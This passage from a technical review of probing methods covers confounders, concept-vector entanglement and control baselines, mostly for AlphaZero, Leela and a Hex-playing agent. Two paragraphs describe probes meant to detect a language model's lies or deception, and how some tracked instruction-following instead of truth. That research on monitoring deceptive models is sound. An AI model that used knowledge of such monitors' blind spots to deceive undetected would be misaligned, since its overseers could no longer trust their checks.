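Recent work on language models has found large drops of this kind. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict how well a writer knows a language. Their average agreement with the true grades (where 1 is perfect) was 0.587 on texts from the same collections and 38% lower on texts from other collections. The study attributes the drop to correlations between proficiency and the language or topic of a text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests were tested on an independent set of prompts and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that were worded like harmful ones.

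The nearest equivalent in chess is Lomasov and colleagues' test on Chess960, whose shuffled starting positions break many of the usual associations between piece placement and strategic themes. Their probes were significantly less accurate there, probably in part because the probes had relied on those associations. However, Chess960 leaves many other associations intact, including the one between material and mobility.

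### Probes that mix concepts without needing to

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use a correlate of a concept even when the layer encodes the concept clearly. This can happen even under ideal conditions, with the concept and its correlate stored in separate activations and the concept alone sufficient for perfect accuracy. Their result concerns classifiers trained to maximize the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples.

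Here is a small case, in arbitrary units. The probe has to decide which side is more mobile.

| Position | White's mobility advantage | White's material advantage | More mobile side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | White |
| B | −1 | −1 | Black |
| C | 3 | −1 | White |
| D | −3 | 1 | Black |

A probe that uses only the sign of the mobility advantage classifies all four positions correctly, with a margin of 1 because of A and B. A probe that adds mobility and material also does, with every position about 1.41 from the dividing line. Training for the widest margin therefore gives material as much weight as mobility. Material agrees with the label in only two of the four positions, but those two are the closest to the first probe's dividing line. Given a new position with a mobility advantage of 1 and a material deficit of 3, the trained probe wrongly predicts "Black".

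Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if the classes are perfectly separable and training lasts long enough. The AlphaZero probes minimize squared error with a sparsity penalty, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but the penalty can have a similar effect when two concepts are nearly identical. Suppose one activation stores mobility with a standard deviation of 0.25, and another stores a correlate with a standard deviation of 5. Reading mobility requires a larger weight, which incurs a larger penalty. With λ = 0.01, mobility scaled to a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the best sparse probe predicts about 0.04 times mobility plus 0.94 times the correlate. With a correlation of 0.95, the coefficients are 0.80 and 0.18, so the penalty badly distorts the probe's output only when the concepts are nearly identical.

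Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much of a typical probe's accuracy comes from correlates, using a network that classifies photographs. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples images that the first had wrongly classified as containing the object. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, but these probes still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so correlates alone recovered about three-quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance.

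That proportion may not apply to chess. Fifty images of each kind are very few for a layer with thousands of activations, while the AlphaZero probes used at least 50,000 positions. The same experiment would be easy to run on a chess network. A researcher could collect positions where a probe wrongly predicts a mate threat, train a second probe on them, and test how well it detects real mate threats.

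### Entangled concept directions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, often called a concept activation vector. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls one concept's vector entangled with a second concept if it also separates examples of the second concept from the rest. In chess, a "mobility" vector would be entangled with material if it also pointed from positions with less material to positions with more.

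One experiment tested whether correlated concepts get similar vectors by training a network on each of three versions of a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

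Entanglement can also make a network appear to use a concept when it doesn't. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often a small step along a concept's vector raised the network's score for "striped triangle". In the version where only triangles were red, steps along the "red" vector usually raised the score, although colour is irrelevant to whether a shape is a striped triangle. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not rely on red. The steps raised the score because the "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle".

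The negative examples also affect the direction. In a test on skin images, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for "regular" and "irregular" blood-vessel patterns, using the same images with no such pattern as negatives for both. Although the two concepts are opposites, their vectors were more similar to each other than to those of most other concepts, probably because both detected the presence of any pattern. A chess probe for high mobility has the same weakness if most of its negative examples are endgames, since it can succeed by detecting a crowded board.

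Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts, and list the AlphaZero study among those that could have benefited from checking for entanglement. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. But for sparse probes, low similarity is weak evidence against entanglement. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites an older statistical result that an L1 penalty picks arbitrarily from a group of correlated inputs. If two activations store material, the mobility probe might use one and the material probe the other. The vectors would then be at right angles even though both probes read material. Checking how closely the probes' predictions correlate would reveal the overlap.

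### Taking material out

The most direct remedy is to compare positions that have the same material. Another is to subtract the part of the label that material predicts and test the probe on the remainder. The example below applies both to four positions, using a mobility label in engine points.

| Position | Material difference | Mobility label | Predicted from material | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
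| A | 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| C | −3 | −10 | −30 | 20 |
| D | −3 | −50 | −30 | −20 |

The best straight-line prediction of mobility from material is ten points of mobility for each point of material. A probe that reads only material makes this prediction and has an r² of 0.69. It scores 0 on the part of mobility that material doesn't predict, and it cannot distinguish A from B or C from D.

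Now take a better probe that predicts 40, 20, −20 and −40. Its r² on the original label is 0.92. After subtracting the material predictions, its outputs are 10, −10, 10 and −10, which gives an r² of 0.75 on the remainder. If R² is the probe's ordinary score and ρ² is the score from material alone, the general formula is

(R² − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²).

The formula assumes that the probe's errors are unrelated to material. High scores can be misleading when the confounder is strong. If material alone gives an r² of 0.64, then by this formula a probe with an r² of 0.70 explains only a sixth of the variance that material leaves unexplained.

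Matching is easy to understand but discards data. Two positions with the same material count can still have different pieces, and a rook has very different mobility from a knight and two pawns. Matching the number of each piece type on both sides would also fix the game phase, but it leaves far fewer positions. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* takes a coarser approach, dividing positions into eight groups by number of pieces and scoring its probes separately on each. Its probes for king safety and threats did relatively better early in the game and again in one endgame group. The number of pieces varies little within a group, so it can't explain much of the score there, but the difference in material between the sides still varies.

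A stricter form of matching compares positions that follow from the same starting point. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) used a Leela network and paired positions from a good line of play with positions from a worse one. A linear probe trained to tell them apart reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.54 to 0.58, where guessing gives about 0.5 if both kinds are equally common. The probe saw the activations only after another model had compressed them, so the low score doesn't mean that the network fails to distinguish good lines from bad ones. Still, it illustrates that concepts can be much harder to decode once matching removes the easy differences between positions.

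Residual labels, the remainders in the example, keep all the data but can understate how well a layer encodes a concept. Suppose a layer encodes mobility perfectly but doesn't encode material. In the example, the best probe on that layer scores only 0.31 on the remainder, because the activations lack the material count needed to calculate it. A probe on the same layer would still perfectly distinguish positions by mobility if they were matched on material. A joint probe avoids the problem by taking the material count as an input alongside the activations. The researcher then measures how much adding the activations improves the prediction over material alone.

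Partial correlation is a similar correction. It subtracts the part that material predicts from both the label and the probe's output, then correlates the remainders. For the better probe in the example, the result is 1 even though the remaining predictions are half as large as they should be, because correlation ignores scale. Partial correlation is therefore a more lenient test than r².

All of these corrections depend on measuring the confounder accurately. The network may weight pieces differently from the 1-3-3-5-9 count. Suppose a layer encodes only its own version of material, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the mobility label and 0.9 with the plain count, and the count is related to mobility only through that version. After the researcher removes the plain count, the layer still explains about 25% of the remaining variance in the mobility label, even though it encodes nothing specific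 to mobility. A linear correction also misses nonlinear relations. In Stockfish's mobility tables, each additional square adds less to the score, so some of the effect of material is likely to survive the correction.

Removing several confounders at once makes the estimates less stable. A researcher could predict each activation from material, mobility and phase together, so that each coefficient describes one concept with the others held fixed. But if two concepts have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their estimated coefficients is about ten times what it would be if they were independent. And if one label is an exact combination of others, such as White's mobility minus Black's, no amount of data can separate their effects.

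It is also unclear whether material should count as a confounder for mobility. An extra rook makes a side more mobile, so removing the effect of material also removes part of mobility. The corrected score measures only the information about mobility that the layer has beyond what the material count supplies, so a low score would not show that the network ignores mobility.

### Positions that break the link

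A researcher can look for positions that go against the correlation instead of correcting for it. In these positions, the side with less material has more active pieces, as often happens after a sacrifice. If White is a knight down but has a mobility advantage of 20, the material-only probe from the example predicts −30.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a measure. They compare a probe's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails with that of a cleaner probe, trained on data in which the confounder has a single value. Their score is

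|1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the cleaner probe|.

For mobility, the cleaner probe could be trained on positions with level material. If it were right on 80% of the sacrifice positions and the ordinary probe on 60%, the score would be 0.25. A score near 0 means the ordinary probe does about as well as the cleaner one.

Adding such examples to the training data can also produce a better probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that several earlier lie-detection probes apparently tracked whether a language model was following its instructions, which usually goes along with telling the truth. A probe trained partly on examples with conflicting instructions reached an AUC of 0.98 on a role-play test, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for most of the earlier probes. It also got perfect scores on three data sets built to expose confounders.

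The activations may well contain a more reliable signal that ordinary probe training misses. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on different kinds of deception. A probe restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components of the activations did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. Choosing the components required labels from the new data, though, so the result shows that a transferable probe exists but not how to find one in advance. Chess researchers can get such labels more easily, by running Stockfish on any unusual positions they collect.

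A probe that normally reads mobility could still fail on unusual positions, because the network may represent material differently after a sacrifice than in a quiet position. Testing the cleaner probe on the same positions helps, because it should fail too if the network's representation has changed.

### When no edit changes only one concept

Editing the board would show which concept a probe reads if a researcher could change one concept and leave the rest alone. McGrath and colleagues explain why this can be impossible. Suppose Black is to move and a white rook threatens Black's queen, which stands between the rook and Black's king. Moving the queen out of the rook's line removes the threat but leaves Black in check. Stockfish 12 prints no evaluation terms when the side to move is in check, so there are no new labels to compare.

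Other edits avoid the check but have different side effects. Removing the rook changes material by five points, and placing a pawn in the rook's path changes material, pawn structure and mobility. A researcher can try several such edits and see whether the probe's output changes in the same way each time. If it does, any one side effect is less likely to explain the change, but anything the edits have in common could still be the cause.

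Changing the activations directly avoids the limits imposed by the rules of chess, but the researcher still needs to know which direction represents the concept. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly removes the directions a probe uses. They started with a text classifier that did not rely on the unwanted concept, so removing that concept should have left its accuracy unchanged. In their synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, because the probe's directions also contained features that the classifier needed. The drop therefore did not prove that the classifier used the concept. McGrath and colleagues note that a large change can also push activations far outside their normal range, where the network's later calculations may no longer make sense.

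Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) that even retraining a network without a concept is not a clean intervention, because leaving out the positions that contain the concept changes the mix of game phases and may also remove other useful concepts.

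## What a probe score must be compared with

An r² of 0.6 for king safety is hard to interpret on its own. If a probe could reach 0.5 from the piece positions alone, or from the activations of a network with random weights, most of the score would not be due to what the trained network learned.

McGrath and colleagues trained two kinds of control probe in the AlphaZero study, one on the raw input instead of a layer's activations and the other to predict random numbers instead of concepts. Their plots also include the network at step 0, before any training. Researchers who study language models have added control tasks and code lengths.

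### The raw input

A probe on the input planes tests whether a label is easy to predict from the board alone. If this probe scores as well as one on block 10, the layers in between have not made the label easier to predict. Some AlphaZero concepts have high scores at every layer and checkpoint. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these labels take few different values or that a probe can predict them directly from the input. In either case, a high score at the last block is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

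A higher probe score on the network's activations than on its input is also weaker evidence than it seems. For example, the difference in piece count is an exact weighted sum of the input planes, yet the sparse probe could predict it only after the network was trained, probably because the penalty on the many weights the probe needs outweighs the gain in accuracy.

If a layer only computes this sum and stores it in one activation, the probe needs a single weight of about 1. With λ = 0.003, the penalty falls from about 8 to 0.003, and r² rises to almost 1, even though the layer has only done an addition that a linear probe could have done itself.

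A gain over the input can therefore mean that a layer computes something nonlinear or that it gathers scattered information into fewer activations. McGrath and colleagues favour the second explanation for piece count. The gain is still a finding about AlphaZero, since training apparently led the network to store the material balance compactly, but it is not evidence of a new computation.

Fitting the input probe without a sparsity penalty would separate the two explanations. The pieces in the current position take up only 768 of the input's 7,616 numbers, so 100,000 training positions provide about 130 per weight, and the probe would overfit only slightly. If a sparse probe on block 10 clearly beats this input probe, the gain cannot be explained by the network storing a weighted sum of piece positions compactly. Piece count would fail this test because the input probe already scores 1 on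 it.

### Random targets

For their second control, McGrath and colleagues replace the concept with a random number for each position, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They intend this control to show that the probes pick up specific concepts and do not just separate arbitrary points. How well it shows this depends on which positions the researcher uses to score the probes.

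On the training positions, random targets measure how much a probe can memorize. If a linear probe has p weights, no penalty and n training positions, its expected r² on random targets is about p/n. With 16,384 weights and 100,000 positions, that is 0.16, although there is nothing to learn. On new positions the memorized noise does harm, and the expected r² is about

−p/(n − p) = −0.20.

The sparsity penalty moves both figures towards 0.

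The scores in the AlphaZero plots come from unseen positions, where no probe can predict fresh random numbers except by luck. This is true whether the network is trained, untrained or broken, so the random-number control cannot distinguish between them. It can reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as putting the same positions in both the training and test sets, because a probe could then memorize their numbers and score above 0.

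Random numbers are also a poor substitute for a concept because they have no structure. King safety usually changes little when a pawn moves on the far side of the board, whereas a random target changes completely. Many meaningless labels would be partly predictable if they varied as smoothly as king safety does, so a stricter control needs a meaningless label that has structure.

### An untrained network

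One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture, given the same positions. If a probe scores as well on it as on the trained network, the architecture, the input and the probe are enough to explain the score.

This baseline can be surprisingly high, because random layers turn the input into thousands of nonlinear features and a linear probe can combine whichever of them happen to help. Take the earlier label that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The best linear probe on a and b has an r² of 0. Now pass the inputs through three units with arbitrary weights, each of which sets negative results to zero, as AlphaZero's blocks do:

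h₁ = max(0, 2a − b), h₂ = max(0, 3b − a), h₃ = max(0, a + b).

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Label | 1.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 1.4h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The probe in the last column matches the label exactly, so r² rises from 0 to 1 even though the layer is untrained. With different weights, the probe would have to use a different combination, and some sets of three units would not work, but a layer with many random units almost always contains one that works.

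Random features can help a probe only so much in chess, because two pieces can stand on the board in more than 250,000 ways and a layer with 16,384 activations cannot represent each arrangement separately. Random features probably help most with labels that depend on a few neighbouring squares, such as whether one pawn protects another. They should help less with mate threats, which can involve pieces all over the board.

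Random layers can also help a probe by mixing information from different parts of the input. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained nonlinear probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probes were right 91.3% of the time when they used ELMo's context-free word representations. Adding layers with random weights raised this to 95.7%, because those layers mix in information from neighbouring words. Trained layers reached 97.8%. The AlphaZero probes would gain less from such mixing, since they already read all 64 squares at once.

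If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, training made the label easier to read, but the probe may still be reading a correlate, such as material instead of mobility. The trained network also scores higher on piece count, which needs no nonlinear computation, so a higher score does not by itself show that the network learned such a computation. The comparison also does not show that a concept matters to play. In tests on game-playing networks, an untrained baseline did not help predict which concepts mattered.

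The comparison is fair only if the activations of both networks are on the same scale, because the sparsity penalty favours larger activations.

### Random weights in chess networks

The best-known random-weight comparison in chess concerns future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with 15 transformer layers, run without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. They trained a probe on these puzzles to predict which square the player would move to after the opponent's reply.

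The probe scores each candidate square for the later move by multiplying that square's activations, through a learned matrix, with those from the square where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialized copy, with margins of about 1 and 2 points, respectively.

A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe learned something even from random weights. Part of the 15% may come from knowing where the first move lands, and part from random layers carrying information between squares. But the 77-point gap makes it very likely that training made the future move much easier to read. The result applies to hard puzzles that Leela solved, where the network is especially likely to have found the right continuation.

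*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the test on the same Leela network and adds 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The probes reached 90% accuracy on solved puzzles and 79% on forgotten ones.

The forgotten puzzles may be harder for any probe, since probes on a randomly initialized network also did worse on them. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Leela represents future moves less clearly in these puzzles. The probes also trained on 70% of each set, which was about 16,500 solved puzzles but only 6,050 forgotten ones. Training on equal numbers of each would show how much of the 11-point gap is due to the amount of training data.

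A random-weight baseline can also look good because of how researchers report it. Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a language model trained to predict the next character in written records of chess games. When the model had random weights, a probe for the players' Elo ratings missed by 215 points on average. Karvonen calls such baselines deceptively effective because the ratings in the data covered a narrow range. If ratings were spread evenly over 860 points, always guessing the middle would also miss by 215 on average.

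The probe on the trained model did significantly better, which is evidence that the model had learned to estimate skill. An average error in Elo points is hard to interpret without the spread of the ratings, which r² already takes into account.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed labels that have structure but no meaning. They began with the task of predicting each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always count as an adjective, whatever the sentence. Grammar is no help here, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They then define

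selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task. But the larger one can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy reveals less about ELMo. Its mistakes also suggest this. It often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun, then combined them itself.

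Words recur in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, so a probe that memorizes a word's random tag can use it on new sentences. The random targets in the AlphaZero study don't allow this, because a number memorized for one chess position is useless on any other. Only the control tasks therefore measure memorization on unseen data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which would cover both methods.

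A chess control with random labels would need to assign them by a feature that recurs across positions. One candidate is the pair of squares the two kings occupy, which has 3,612 legal values. A researcher could give each pair a random number, label every position with its pair's number, and subtract the probe's r² on this label from its r² on king safety. Castled kings on g1 and g8 would dominate a sample of human games, so the researcher would have to limit how many positions share a pair. Research on the board game Hex has used a different control, based on scrambled boards.

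The choice of control affects the result. Pimentel and colleagues object that giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes the real task hard, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is to memorize the known words and guess the most common tag for the rest. The king-square control has a similar weakness, because it depends on two squares while king safety depends on dozens.

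Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first, although its accuracy on the real task was 0.6 points lower. The gain came entirely from a 6.0-point drop in accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on grammar. Similarly, if a late AlphaZero block no longer encoded the kings' exact squares, a probe on it would have higher selectivity against the king-square control, even if the block represented king safety no better.

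The same effect complicates comparisons with untrained networks. A linear probe was right 96.3% of the time on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers, almost as often as on the trained second layer. But its selectivity on the untrained version was only 20.6, so it may have reached that accuracy mainly by recognizing words. Equal accuracy on trained and untrained networks therefore does not prove that training added nothing.

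*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the opposite pattern, with control accuracy falling substantially on a random model. In both results, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, so selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same layer. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes, which could score well just by memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb.

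### Measuring effort with code length

A probe's final accuracy does not show how difficult it was to learn the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov measure this difficulty with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%.

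The receiver also needs the probe. In one version of the method, the online code, sender and receiver train identical probes as the labels arrive. The first block costs the full price, because neither side has learned anything yet. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far. The total for labels with K possible values is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

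where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next one.

This illustration uses 800 positions, half labelled yes and half no for mate threats. Each percentage is the probability that a probe gives to the correct label, assumed to be the same for every position in a block.

| Positions in the block | Trained network | Bits | Untrained network | Bits |
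|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 80% | 32 | 60% | 74 |
| 200 | 90% | 30 | 70% | 103 |
| 400 | 90% | 61 | 90% | 61 |
| Total | | 223 | | 337 |

Both probes end up equally good, so comparing their final scores would show no difference. The code for the untrained network is 50% longer because its probe needed more examples to reach the same score.

Voita and Titov found such differences in practice. On ELMo's context-free word representations, a probe with two hidden layers predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and random tags with 96.3%, which made the random task look easier. But the code length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

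Code length also separated trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy did. At ELMo's first contextual layer, part-of-speech accuracy differed by only 2.1 points, but the code length was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

McGrath and colleagues list description-length probing among the methods that might reduce the problems caused by sparsity. The method would be fairly simple to apply to AlphaZero, since its online-coding version only requires refitting an ordinary probe on growing samples. For numerical labels, a researcher would also have to turn the predictions into probabilities, for example by sorting king-safety scores into bands. Even a short description length would not rule out the possibility that the probe is detecting something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself.

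### Which claim each comparison supports

None of these comparisons tests whether the network uses the information.

| Comparison that the probe beats | Claim it supports | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean | A linear probe can partly predict the label from the layer | The piece positions alone |
| Raw input, same sparse probe | The label is easier to read from the layer than from the board | Compact storage of a simple sum, or random nonlinear features |
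| Raw input, no penalty | The layer offers more than a weighted sum of piece positions | Random nonlinear features |
| Random targets on unseen positions | The score does not come from repeated test positions | Almost anything about the network or the label |
| Untrained network | Training made the label easier to read | A correlated concept, or compact storage |
| Control task | The probe does more than memorize recurring features | A layer that has lost the details needed for memorizing |
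| Code length on an untrained network or control task | The probe finds the pattern with less effort | A correlated concept that is easy to read |

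## Hex: concepts defined by rule, tested for decoding and for use

Stockfish's labels depend on what programmers thought each feature was worth. Hex, a board game with much simpler rules, has patterns whose consequences a player can prove, so researchers can label them without relying on an engine's evaluation. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed a Hex-playing network for nine such patterns. They also tested whether the agent could use each pattern in play, because a probe score can't show this.

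### Patterns with provable consequences

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Stones stay in place for the rest of the game. Every game has a winner, and with perfect play the first player wins.

The simplest pattern is the bridge, two stones of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner takes the other, so the opponent cannot separate the stones.

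| Pattern | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Bridge | The owner can always connect the two stones |
| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Larger patterns that also guarantee a connection |
| Edge template | A single stone can always connect to a nearby edge |
| Ladder bottleneck | The attacker advances along an edge, but the defender blocks every step until the blocks form a winning chain |
| Ladder escape | The attacker already has a stone further along the ladder, reaches it and breaks through |
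| Dead cell | However the players fill the rest of the board, this cell's colour cannot change the winner |
| Captured cells | If the opponent plays in one, the owner can reply in another and make the opponent's stone dead |

Whether a bridge label is correct doesn't depend on who assigns it or on the version of a Hex engine. But the label shows only that two stones can connect, not how much the connection is worth, which a Stockfish term is meant to estimate. A bridge in a remote corner, for example, may be worth nothing.

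Labels defined by rule can still be wrong. Whether a cell is dead depends on the whole board and is hard to compute in general, so Lovering and colleagues use small patterns that are known to make a cell dead. A board without such a pattern may still contain a dead cell.

### Boards with and without a pattern

The study uses an AlphaZero-style agent that Andy Jones had trained and published for 9×9 Hex. Its network has 8 layers of 512 units, and its search examines 64 nodes per move. Playing Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional Hex program. Black cannot lose with perfect play, so the agent must have made at least one mistake in each game it lost.

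Lovering and colleagues probed the network at 21 checkpoints, using 2,500 artificial boards for each concept. To make a positive example, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy stones. Negative examples had similar numbers of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered at random, so a probe could not succeed just by counting stones. They used about 2,000 boards for training and 500 for testing.

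Scattering the stones can recreate the pattern by accident. There are 3,240 ways to place two stones on a 9×9 board, and 176 of these have the spacing of a bridge, so about 5% of the negative examples for bridges would contain a bridge unless the researchers removed such examples. Enemy stones in the cells between the two stones would break some of these bridges. The effect on the scores is small, since a perfect detector would lose at most about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

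A more serious limitation is that these boards do not come from games. The AlphaZero study used positions that people had reached in play, whereas placing enemy stones at random produces boards that would rarely occur in the Hex agent's games. Constructing the boards lets researchers control how the positive and negative examples differ, but the probes might be more or less accurate on ordinary positions.

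As a baseline, Lovering and colleagues scrambled the boards by applying the same random permutation of cells to each one. This kept all the information on each board, but stones that had been adjacent usually no longer were. They then trained new probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards, using the original labels, and reported selectivity as the difference in accuracy between the original probes and the new ones.

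A linear probe on the board itself would do equally well before and after this control scrambles the cells, because its weights could move with them. Anything a probe can predict from the positions of single stones should therefore add little to selectivity. Suppose a ladder pattern always puts a stone on the second row, while the negative examples scatter that stone over all nine rows. A probe that only checks for a stone on the second row gets every positive example and 8 out of 9 negative ones right, so its accuracy is 94%. It can do the same on the scrambled boards by checking the nine cells that row was moved to.

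This may be what happened with ladders, which even the control probes predicted easily. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders are easy because they occur along the edges and have few possible arrangements. A bridge can appear almost anywhere, and detecting it requires checking the relative positions of two stones.

By the end of training, probes found the connecting patterns with high selectivity, but scores were lower for dead and captured cells. All the scores are slightly inflated because Lovering and colleagues report each concept at the layer with the highest test accuracy. At 90% accuracy on 500 boards, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so picking the best of nine equally good layers could add up to about 2 points, which is too little to account for the main result.

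### Why the last layers might read a pattern best

Most of the connecting patterns have two versions. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone and helps its owner only later. In the short-term version, additional stones link it to the owner's edges, so completing it wins the game. Probes decode the short-term versions best from the final layers and the long-term versions from the middle layers.

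One explanation is that the network identifies useful shapes first and works out their immediate consequences later. But the two sets share only four concepts, the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span. Dead and captured cells appear only in the long-term set, and edges and ladders only in the short-term set. A comparison restricted to the four shared concepts would be cleaner.

Short-term boards are also confounded by who is winning. The owner of an intact pattern has a won game, but scattering the stones probably breaks the chain and may well leave the owner losing. A probe could therefore score well by detecting which side is winning, which the network must represent in its last layers to produce its value output. Training a second probe on the value output alone would show how much of the score this explains. Matching the positive and negative examples by winner would be better still,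 and is feasible on a 9×9 board because MoHex can play perfectly at that size.

### Making the agent use the pattern or lose

For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept and repeated each test with three random seeds. To test the bridge, they placed it on the board and linked it to both of Black's edges. They extended White's chains up to the bridge, so that White would win if Black failed to connect. White then played in one of the two cells between the stones, and Black had to play in the other. The tests for larger patterns worked the same way, with different forcing moves and expected replies.

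The tests need to be this strict because the agent is trained only on the game's result, not on how quickly it wins. Lovering and colleagues describe a position in which three bridges guarantee Black's win. The agent valued most of the sensible moves above 0.98, and it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games continued from that position. An agent that understands bridges could therefore still ignore one in such a position. When the researchers removed the opponent's threat, pass rates fell for the connecting patterns too.

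By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a random move would rarely be right on a board with dozens of empty cells. However, the researchers acknowledge that every one of these tests can also be described as stopping an opponent who is about to win. An agent with that general skill might pass without distinguishing a bridge from a crescent. Pass rates differed between patterns, which suggests that the pattern matters, but the differences were small.

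### Search first, network later

The researchers ran the tests on the full agent, with search, and on the policy network alone. The full agent began to improve about halfway through training, before the policy network did and before most of the probes became more accurate. The exception was ladders, which probes could detect early. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts and the network then learns them by imitating the search.

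The order makes sense for the bridge because Black's correct reply completes the chain and ends the game. A search that tries this move once finds the win, even if the network has no representation of bridges. Early in training, 64 nodes may not be enough to find it, because the network gives little guidance and trying each move once on a board with 60 empty cells takes nearly the whole search.

The timing is weaker evidence for the conclusion. Pass rates and probe accuracy are measured on different scales, and the point at which each "starts to improve" depends on the threshold. The tests and probes also use different boards. A better experiment for measuring what the network has learned would change only what the search supplies during training.

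Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *When Search Teaches Style*, using Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. They trained one group of networks with a small rule-based module that identified urgent moves, such as blocking four in a row, and restricted the search to them. They trained another group without the module, then tested both groups using ordinary search with the module switched off.

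| Test without the module | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku: urgent defences found | 13.8% | 26.3% |
| Go: urgent defences found | 0.6% | 33.8% |

Networks can therefore learn from what the search supplies, but in this experiment they learned only part of it. With the module switched on, both groups found nearly all the defences. In a separate comparison, training with the module gave an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of position but only 1.3 points on new ones. Because the module is an extra source of advice and not the search itself, these figures do not measure how much the Hex network learned from its search. They do make Lovering and colleagues' account more plausible and give a reason to test it on unfamiliar arrangements of stones.

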